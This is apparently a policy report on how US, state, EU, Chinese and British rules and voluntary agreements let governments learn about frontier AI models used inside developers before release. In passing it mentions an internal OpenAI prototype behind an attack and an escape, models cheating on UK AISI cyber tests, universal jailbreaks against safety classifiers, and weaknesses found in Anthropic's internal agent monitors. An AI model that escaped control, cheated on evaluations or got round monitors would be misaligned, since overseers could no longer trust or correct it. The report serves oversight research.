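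Regulators also had leverage over Volkswagen, which could not sell next year's cars without their approval. Similarly, a drug company needs the FDA's goodwill because it hopes to sell the drug one day. An AI developer that plans to keep a model for its own research does not need permission to sell it, so a rule for such models would need penalties or some other form of leverage.

Drug trials are the closest match of the three, because the duty to report begins before the product goes on sale. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to file its test results with an agency before staff began using a model for real work, then report serious incidents within days. But internal use of a model often has no starting point as obvious as a trial's first dose. Nearly everyone who could notice a problem with an internal model is also the developer's employee, whereas many of the doctors,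 hospital ethics board members and volunteers involved in a drug trial don't work for the drug company and can report problems themselves.

The FDA's waiting period would also be a greater burden on AI companies. Thirty days is less than 1% of the decade or so that a drug often takes to develop, but about half of the two-month lead that the America First Policy Institute attributes to undisclosed models. Developers would therefore oppose a compulsory wait much more strongly than drug companies do. Requiring companies to notify officials, but not to wait, would avoid most of that burden. Under such a rule, officials would have known about Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. To learn about the behaviour that Anthropic discovered later, they would have needed a follow-up report of the kind that the Pennsylvania researchers failed to make.

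## What must developers tell governments by law?

No AI law works like the FDA's rule for drug trials. In the United States, a developer can let its own staff use a powerful new model without first notifying the government, and the reports it files later may never name that model. The European Union comes closest to requiring early notice, but it is unclear whether the duty covers a model the company does not plan to sell.

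To compare what each law would reveal, suppose an American developer trains a model between August and December 2026 using 2 × 10^26 operations, which is above every compute threshold in these laws. On 1 January 2027 its staff begin using the model for research and programming. Nothing goes wrong with it, and nobody outside the company gets access before 1 July. The company earns well over $500 million a year, has offices in California, New York and Dublin, and sells older models in Europe.

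### The federal duty that lapsed

The United States briefly had a rule that would have covered this model before its training began. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The order required companies to report to the federal government if they were training, or intended to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. They had to describe the training, say who held the weights and how they protected them, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm. These requirements applied whether or not the company released the model.

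In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent system. Every quarter, companies would notify the department of any training run above the threshold that they planned for the next six months. The department would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. In the example, the company would have had to report its August training run in April 2026, more than eight months before staff began using the model. Wilful failure to report under the Defense Production Act can bring a fine of up to $10,000, which is negligible for a frontier developer, and up to a year in prison, which its executives would take seriously.

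Officials would have learned much less about what staff did with the model afterwards. The order required companies to report test results but not internal use, and a company that had not yet run a test had no result to send. Even so, the system would have solved the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, because officials would have known which company to ask and roughly when.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the proposed rule never became final. Because the duty came from an executive order, the president could end it alone. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, directs agencies to eliminate regulatory barriers to AI. The Super Intelligence Force's instruction of October 2026 is a partial successor, but it concerns incidents, and the company in the example has none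 to report.

### California: a summary every three months

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million.

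Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. The law defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, but lending it to an outside evaluator does not count. The company in the example therefore does not have to publish anything about its new model before July.

The developer does have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal ...". A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth more than $1 billion. The model must also contribute to the incident in one of a few listed ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without supervision, or evading its developer's control.

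The summary is due every three months, so officials might first hear about the model on 31 March. The developer can also choose "another reasonable schedule" without the office's consent, as long as it informs the office in writing. Even on the standard schedule, about a third of models will be public before the summary is due if companies typically release them after two months of internal use and start using them at random points in a quarter.

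SB 53 also leaves the content of the summary almost entirely to the developer, which does not have to name the model, state its training compute or include test results. Charnock and colleagues observe that the law does not specify what developers should disclose about internal deployments. They would want to know, for instance, how long a model works without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, but a company could comply without giving either figure. A one-page statement that the company had reviewed its internal use of models and judged the risk low would probably be enough, and an official who read it could not tell that a new model had arrived in January.

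The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. A company would be taking a legal risk if it called the risk "low" while its own staff were alarmed, but might not be if it called the risk "low" because it had not looked very hard.

Much of the criticism of SB 53 concerns the phrase "extensively internally", which the law does not define. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they review the risks before they deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Each company decides how much use counts as extensive, but if its framework defines the term, the state can penalise the company for ignoring that definition. The phrase applies only to this review. The quarterly summary covers internal use of any extent, so a company cannot avoid it by limiting the number of users.

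SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The official form asks whether the incident involved internal use. But if foreign spies copied the example model's weights in April 2027, the theft would become a critical safety incident under SB 53 only if it led to death, injury or some other catastrophic harm. By then, a warning would come too late to be useful to defenders.

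Under SB 53, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large developers. A company with little revenue but enough computing power to train a frontier model, as Safe Superintelligence may be, must also report incidents, but the law sets no penalty if it doesn't. Such a company does not have to send internal-use summaries.

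Information that developers give California might also not reach the federal government. SB 53 expressly allows the state to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. That provision does not mention the internal-use summaries, which are the documents most likely to reveal an undisclosed model, and the office must restrict them to staff with "a specific need to know".

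### California's first year

SB 53 exempts the reports that companies file from the state's public-records law, so outsiders have little way of counting those filed in the first year. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an annual report on incidents, without naming the companies. That report need not cover the internal-use summaries, so legislators may not even learn how many developers sent one.

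California's official count of critical safety incidents for 2026 could be misleadingly low, perhaps zero, even if every company obeyed the law, because few of that year's break-ins by AI models clearly met the law's definition of such an incident.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research organisation, nevertheless calls SB 53 "a critical first step". The report presents the law as a response to a dilemma. Rules written too early may lock in bad policy, but waiting for better evidence may leave the public exposed. The law is meant to produce that evidence. It relies on companies to manage the risks and disclose what they find, and on public bodies to check.

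A year after the law passed, the report still treated some basic questions as undecided, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also called for California to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, which implies that the present rules don't guarantee this. Several people involved in the report know the subject first-hand. One writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

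Incident reporting was rare before the law required it. Shortly before the law took effect, CalMatters (2025) reported that only three of 13 companies in a Stanford study regularly produced incident reports. It is harder to establish whether companies are complying. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the enacted law does not. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a briefing by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that enforcement will have to rely on journalists, tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

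### New York: a register of companies

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day the example begins. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's thresholds and most of its definitions. Like California's law, it uses the phrase "extensively internally" without defining it.

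Unlike California, New York will have a register of large developers, so its officials will know which companies to ask for information. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among those that must register.

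The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, but includes nothing about its models. If the company in the example failed to register, the office could fine it $1,000 a day, or $181,000 over the six months. The attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and $3 million for each later one.

New York's internal-use summaries can be as vague as California's, but they are harder to postpone. A developer that wants to file less often than every three months needs DIGIT's agreement, and the department's current guidance sets quarterly deadlines, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. DIGIT may also share the summaries with other government bodies, which SB 53 does not expressly allow California's office to do. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide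 Without New Legislation* that states could exchange them securely through a platform already used in financial regulation. A federal agency might therefore learn about a model from New York even if California had already received a similar summary and not shared it.

Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that it has occurred. They can't gain time by putting off a formal finding. But New York copied California's list of critical safety incidents, so a theft of weights that had not yet hurt anyone would probably go unreported there too.

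The act also lets DIGIT consider additional reporting requirements by regulation, which seems broad enough to cover a confidential list of models in internal use. SB 53 gives California's office no comparable general power. DIGIT is new, though, and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported the office's first full-time appointment only in September 2026, with more staff due to follow.

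The act is also limited to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. If the company in the example trained the model elsewhere and gave its New York staff no access, it could argue that the act did not cover the model.

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Beginning in 2028, it adds annual independent audits of whether developers comply with their safety duties. An auditor inside the company might well find an undisclosed model, but the six months in the example would end before the first audit.

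All these state laws are politically vulnerable. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to challenge state AI regulation he considered burdensome, as Alston & Bird reported. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, nonetheless describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. But a framework describes how a company treats its models in general, so even if every state required one, officials would not necessarily learn which models a company has.

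### The European Union: early notice, if the model is for sale

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing power in advance, so they may have to give notice long before training ends. The model in the example would pass the EU threshold after using 5% of its training compute, about a week into a five-month run. The Commission could then know about the model about four months before staff began using it.

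Whether the company has to send that notice may depend on its plans. The act was written largely as product law. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and it defines a model's "provider" as a company that puts it on the market. A developer that intends to sell the model in Europe will have to notify the Commission at some point, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines favour doing so early. A developer that plans to keep the model for itself can argue that it is not a provider. Officials can't see a company's intentions, so they can learn little from a missing notice.

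The act might also apply through its rules on AI systems that a company "puts into service", a term that includes supplying a system for its own use in the Union. A system here is a model together with the software through which people use it. Kwon and Casper think these rules probably cover internal deployment. They consider the main exception narrow because it applies only to systems built and used solely for scientific research and development.

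Other parts of the act support the opposite view. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a system is sold or put into service. It also has recitals, explanatory passages that guide courts in interpreting an EU law. According to one recital, a company's own model does not count as on the market if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

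In the example, the answer may depend on what staff do with the model. If it writes code for the company's commercial chatbot, the company will find it hard to argue that the work is inessential. If it only runs experiments, that argument is stronger. A system used only in San Francisco is also not in service in the Union, so the company could withhold the new model from its Dublin office to keep it out of service there.

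Even if the act applies, the most informative document may not arrive until July. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the Code of Practice, a detailed set of commitments they may choose to sign. Signatories send the AI Office a company-wide safety framework and a Model Report for each model, covering its risk assessment and safeguards. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out, disclosures under the EU act go directly to regulators, whereas California's transparency reports are public.

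But the Model Report is due when the model goes on the market. Kwon and Casper trace this kind of timing to product regulation, which is based on the assumptions that a company finishes developing a product before anyone uses it and that the danger comes from use outside the company. Neither assumption holds when a company uses a model to help build its successor. If the company releases the model in July, its report must describe how staff have already used it, including to develop and test other models, but the AI Office would get this account of the six months only after they had ended.

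Europe's incident rules would reveal more. Kwon and Casper note that the duty to report serious incidents applies throughout a model's life. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If spies copied the weights in April, the AI Office could hear about it within a week, provided the company accepted that the act covered the model.

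Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents and information from providers, test their models itself, and order them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, several hundred times California's limit for a single violation.

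The power to demand information may matter most for undisclosed models, because the Commission could use it without first knowing about a particular model. It could ask a developer to list every model it has trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a false answer could bring a fine. However, the act ties such requests to checking a provider's compliance, so a company might refuse to discuss a model that it considered outside the act. The two sides would then be arguing again about what counts as putting a system into service, but the refusal would at least give the Commission reason to suspect that an undisclosed model existed.

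### China and Britain

China's best-known rules on generative AI, the interim measures of 2023, would not cover the model in the example if a Chinese company had built it. They require security assessments and filings for services that could influence public opinion, but they exclude companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. But the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work, so an agency that suspected the model existed could probably find out without a reporting rule.

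Britain has relied on companies' voluntary agreements with UK AISI. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 does require a buyer to notify ministers before acquiring a large enough stake in a company that does specified kinds of AI work. If the developer in the example were British, the act could require notice of the sale of a quarter of its shares, but would not require notice that it had finished a dangerous new model.

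### The same six months under each law

| Regime | What the developer must report | To whom | When | Detail required | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 with the 2024 proposal (order revoked, rule never final) | the planned training run, then security measures and test results | Commerce Department | from April 2026, before training | answers to the department's questions | $10,000 and a year in prison |
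| California SB 53 | any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | every three months, unless the developer sets another schedule | a summary that need not name the model | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | the company's registration, and the same kind of risk assessment | DIGIT | registration by 1 January 2027, then quarterly summaries | company details, and a summary that need not name the model | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering |
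| EU AI Act, if the company plans to sell the model in Europe | that the model exceeds 10^25 operations | European Commission | within two weeks of knowing, possibly August 2026 | evidence about training compute; a full Model Report only at release | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, if it plans only internal use | possibly nothing | European Commission | depends on whether the act applies | depends on whether the act applies | the same, if the act applies |
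| China's interim measures of 2023 | nothing while the public has no access | – | – | – | – |

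## What do voluntary testing agreements let officials see?

The laws in force mostly give officials documents about a model. American and British officials depend on voluntary agreements to examine the model itself before release. These agreements have given officials access to some of the most capable models in the world, often with the safeguards off, but mainly to models that the developer was about to release.

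### The agreements with CAISI and UK AISI

CAISI has announced testing agreements with five companies. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, announced the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

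Under these agreements, CAISI tests models before their public release and can test them again afterwards. Developers "frequently" supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so testers can also find out what a model can do when its usual safeguards don't block it. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, with experts from other agencies. That probably eases one of the clearance problems, because a government weapons scientist can judge the model's answers directly.

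It is less clear how early CAISI gets a model or how long it can keep it. NIST gave no minimum period. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, says the 2024 agreements promised access to "major new models" before and after public release. "Before" could mean two months or two days, and the wording seems to leave the developer some room to decide which models are major.

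Britain's arrangements use similarly loose language. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* promises UK AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. It also provides for sharing information on signs that AI progress is accelerating. That promise could prove more useful, since a company could tell officials how much an internal model was speeding up its research without handing the model over. Anthropic and OpenAI also work with UK AISI, and in October 2025 both reported that they had let the British and American testers examine their safeguards, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

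Documented cases of an American developer skipping this testing are hard to find, but an outsider would struggle to recognise one. CAISI said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, but did not list the models. It has since stopped publishing its research, and the British government won't say which models its institute has seen. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not cover some frontier companies. The May announcement did not name Meta either, although Meta may have shared a model with CAISI without a formal agreement.

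The clearest gap in what these agreements let officials see is Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen are advanced open models, whose weights anyone can download, and their developers have no reason to show them to US officials before release. One lobbyist told Axios that voluntary review "was never going to be the right tool" for them (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

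### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Most of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), concerns defending government computers, but Section 3 deals with AI models.

Clause (a) directed agencies to build a classified benchmark, a set of tests that scores a model's skill at cyberattack and cyberdefence. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a company may therefore not know in advance whether its model will qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that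 the same official sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The benchmark also measures only cyber skills, so a model with ordinary hacking ability but unusual skill at designing pathogens would not qualify.

Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, who runs a technology think tank, on the NSA's decision: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right about models on sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer. But the agency can't run its benchmark on an unreleased model unless the developer provides access, so a company that declines the programme can in practice also avoid the label.

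Clause (b) called for a voluntary framework with three parts. One lets a developer ask the government whether a model "under development" is a covered frontier model. That phrase seems broad enough to include a model that is still in training or that only staff can use. But the America First Policy Institute notes that it is unclear whether asking involves giving officials access, and if so at what stage. A company could read the clause as offering only a meeting with officials, with no access to the model.

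Another part lets a developer give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run power grids. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that allows five has also complied. The period runs back from that planned release, regardless of how long the developer's own staff have been using the model.

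Mythos Preview shows how much that matters. Anthropic gave it to partner organisations on 7 April, so a 30-day review could have begun on 8 March at the earliest, 12 days after wide internal use started. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, which would have let the review begin on 7 January, seven weeks before wide internal use. According to Breaking Defense, Trump rejected the draft hours before he was due to sign it, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. His adviser David Sacks welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying a release. That is probably true, since companies spend weeks preparing a finished model for sale. Developers can offer a model sooner, but the order includes no request for them to do so.

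Under the rest of clause (b), the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order gives no criteria for choosing them, but officials at least find out who else has the model.

Clause (c) rules out using any of this to create compulsory licensing or preclearance for developing or releasing a model. A developer could ignore all of section 3 without breaking the law. The legal journal Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a system anyway without relying on a statute, and the order does not cite one for that purpose.

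### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, and an official told Axios that the White House did not have to broadcast the framework just because it was unclassified. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models it covers. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on a White House meeting with companies on 4 August.

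Those people told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The risks covered could include biology as well as cyberattacks, but neither "state-of-the-art capabilities" nor "national security risks" is clearly defined. The framework excludes open models. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the framework assigns the review to officials from several offices, and that the White House was still deciding what some of them would do more than a week after the meeting.

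Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, not early versions. This is sensible, because an early version may change so much that its test results soon mean little, and a small agency can't test every one. But by the time a model is ready to launch, the company's staff may have relied on it for weeks. The request also suggests that officials are not using the words "under development" to examine models long before release.

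Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, but did not say whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took this to mean the company's own staff. If she is right, the framework would interrupt internal deployment for up to a month, which no law in force does. It would also give a company a strong reason to submit a model late or keep it out of the review.

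The phrase could instead refer to government employees. According to the same report, the models would sit in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. The order likewise called for protections against insiders when the *government* had access. This reading seems more likely, because companies would probably have protested more loudly if they had to stop using their best model. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says it submitted for review, also provides some indirect evidence. Sottiaux, the head of OpenAI's programming product, called Astra a great competitive advantage before its general release, so staff were evidently using it during at least part of that time. But OpenAI hasn't published the dates of the review, so it's unclear whether staff used Astra while the review was under way.

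Keeping the framework private also limits who can volunteer. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that American allies and companies that officials did not invite had to guess what it contained. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" in Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). A small developer that trains a surprisingly dangerous model may not know whether the government wants to see it.

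### Models that nobody plans to release

The order's review period starts 30 days before a planned release, so it never starts for a model with no planned release. In the example used to compare the laws, staff start using a new model on 1 January 2027. If the company plans to give it to partners on 1 July, officials could get access from 1 June, after five months of internal use. If the company decides in May to keep the model for itself, officials might never get access. The America First Policy Institute calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". It adds that a developer could exploit the loophole by altering a model slightly or by saying that it does not intend to release that version.

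OpenAI submitted Astra, which it intended to sell, but the order gave the company no reason to mention the internal prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

CAISI sees some models that the public cannot use. Its 40 or more evaluations included state-of-the-art models that NIST said in May "remain unreleased". But these may have been models that were weeks from launch, or may have included Mythos Preview, which never went on general sale. NIST's statement therefore doesn't show that any company has handed over a model it meant to keep entirely to itself.

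### Controls on two named models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. These controls were compulsory, but they left a similar gap. Officials were worried about the models' safeguards and also feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use the models. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone, including its American customers.

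| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce bars foreign persons from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| late June | a successor to Mythos reportedly finishes training, with no controls on it |
| 26 June | Commerce lets specific trusted partners use both models, including their foreign staff |
| 26 June | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 to a small group only, at the government's request |
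| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |

The America First Policy Institute's July paper says the controls on both models have been lifted. They were the most direct restriction the government had placed on a developer's *internal* use of a model, because they applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. But they did not cover the models' successors, and officials can name only the models they have heard of. Officials could have written the order to cover any model of equal or greater ability, but they would then have relied on Anthropic to tell them which models qualified.

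### The White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors the abilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and so does an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

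None of these reports goes to the government. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but the accord does not commit them to tell any official which models they have, what those models can do or what the auditor found. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing. According to CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, the document is fewer than 400 words long and includes no penalty. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the companies had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework".

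Unlike the executive order, the accord applies during training, so its controls should cover even a model that a company never releases. An auditor might therefore learn of a model that no official has heard of. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the arrangement "in many ways a positive step". The accord could make the companies safer, but the government will learn what an auditor knows only if somebody decides to pass the information on.

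Federal agencies followed it on 16 October with ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the practices define a "near-miss" as well as an incident. The escape that OpenAI's staff noticed in May would probably have counted as at least a near-miss.

### Speed, trust and candour

Voluntary arrangements are quick to set up. The administration went from an order to a working framework in two months. The Commerce Department took almost eleven months to propose the reporting rule that President Biden's order had called for, and never finished it. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also outlasted Biden's order, surviving the change of government. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, cites the agreements' record to argue that the government does not need coercive powers.

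There is also reasonable evidence that developers trust CAISI. They have handed over models without safeguards, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected a leak, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. But much of that trust depends on particular people, and Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a director whom the government hired and fired within days in April. His replacement resigned after a few months.

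The best evidence of companies' candour came on 2 December 2026, when three US security agencies said that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. The agencies said they had assessed the danger with the companies. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports their conclusion that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Governments would badly want such a warning, but an ordinary duty to report incidents might not have produced it, because nothing had gone wrong. The agencies did not say whether the companies made the disclosures under the framework, under another agreement or because they thought they should.

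Companies may become less open with officials if they come to regret sharing information. The government had reportedly approved Fable 5 before restricting it in June. Two weeks after those restrictions, OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 in advance and held back its open launch at their request. Sam Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). A company watching both cases could reasonably conclude that telling officials less before a launch gives them less to object to.

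### Withdrawal and selective access

The main objection to voluntary agreements is that a developer can stop cooperating at any time. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major companies decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. None of these critics cites a company that has pulled out. But CBS News reported in September that neither the companies nor the government has to say who took part in a review, so a quiet withdrawal might go unnoticed for some time.

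Selective access is a more immediate problem, because a developer can cooperate on one model and leave out another. A developer that gives officials access to its models can also be slow to report accidents. OpenAI had an agreement with CAISI throughout the summer of 2026 and still waited weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded from that year's incidents that voluntary company reports "have proven insufficient". It wants compulsory incident reports and a better view of internal deployments. US Representative Josh Gottheimer has argued that voluntary testing is no substitute for compulsory review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

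Other critics think the arrangements aren't voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that after the June controls no developer could safely refuse a request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, says much the same. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks carried by PYMNTS.

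The claim that companies have no real choice fits models that are about to be launched, while the claim that they are free to walk away fits models kept for a company's own researchers. Officials could delay a launch or restrict the developer's customers, so a developer with a product about to launch will probably cooperate whatever the order says. They have much less to threaten when a model stays inside the company, because there is no launch to delay and they can hardly restrict a model that they don't know exists.

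## Can officials check what developers tell them?

Officials can check much of what a developer says about a model's abilities if the developer gives them access to the model. They are far less able to check how the developer's staff use it, or whether the company has a better model it hasn't mentioned. Government testers have concentrated on abilities, and UK AISI has published detailed results. Companies have only recently begun to let outsiders examine the rest, largely on the companies' own terms.

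### Six levels of access

A developer might tell an agency that its new model cannot break into a well-defended company network, and that its staff use the model only under close monitoring. The first claim is about the model and the second is about the company. How much officials can check depends on what the developer gives them.

| Access, from weakest to strongest | What it could expose | What it could still miss |
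|---|---|---|
| a written summary | a claim that contradicts an earlier one | any consistent falsehood |
| the underlying test data | a conclusion drawn from too few attempts, or from a badly run test | tests that the company left out |
| queries to the model | safeguards that are easy to get round | abilities that the safeguards hide |
| the model with its safeguards removed | an understated ability | how staff use the model, and any other model |
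| internal records and staff interviews | unmonitored use, an omitted model, a warning that managers ignored | records the company withholds, and changes after the visit |
| a permanent presence | a precaution that lapses between reports | work that the company hides from the evaluator |

Charnock and colleagues point out that even a summary has some value because it creates a record against which others can judge the company's later claims. They suggest including scores on a few standard tests, updated every 90 days or after each major internal update, whichever is sooner. If a company's model suddenly improved, the company would then find it harder to claim that nothing had changed.

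Scores can mislead without the data behind them. When UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, the model failed. But it got stuck in the office-computer part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. Cheating can also make scores too high. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its tests of cyber ability.

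Querying a model is most useful for checking claims about its safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI let British and American testers examine safeguards including non-public versions of the classifiers that screen out dangerous requests. According to Charnock and colleagues, the testers found several ways past the safeguards, including "universal jailbreaks", prompts that work across many subjects. But a refusal doesn't show whether the model was unable to answer or only unwilling, so testers also need a version without safeguards.

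Even with complete freedom to test the model, officials could not check the second half of the developer's statement, on how staff use it. METR's work inside companies gives some idea of what officials could learn from records and conversations. Anthropic showed METR existing internal documents and answered written and spoken questions for a report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. Such documents are harder to tailor to an outside reader because staff wrote them for one another. In 2026, David Rein of METR also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A company could therefore promise "close monitoring" in good faith without knowing that its monitoring systems have such weaknesses.

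METR has also examined the conduct of at least one model that was never meant for release, the OpenAI prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It documented that attack with Redwood Research, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. But METR is a private non-profit, so officials learn its findings only if it publishes them or chooses to share them.

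### What UK AISI found

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two ways UK AISI tested the model. In one, AISI set it "capture-the-flag" tasks, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, averaged over five runs. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

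The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

This network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them. It did not know how the model would perform against good defences, so it set out to build a harder test.

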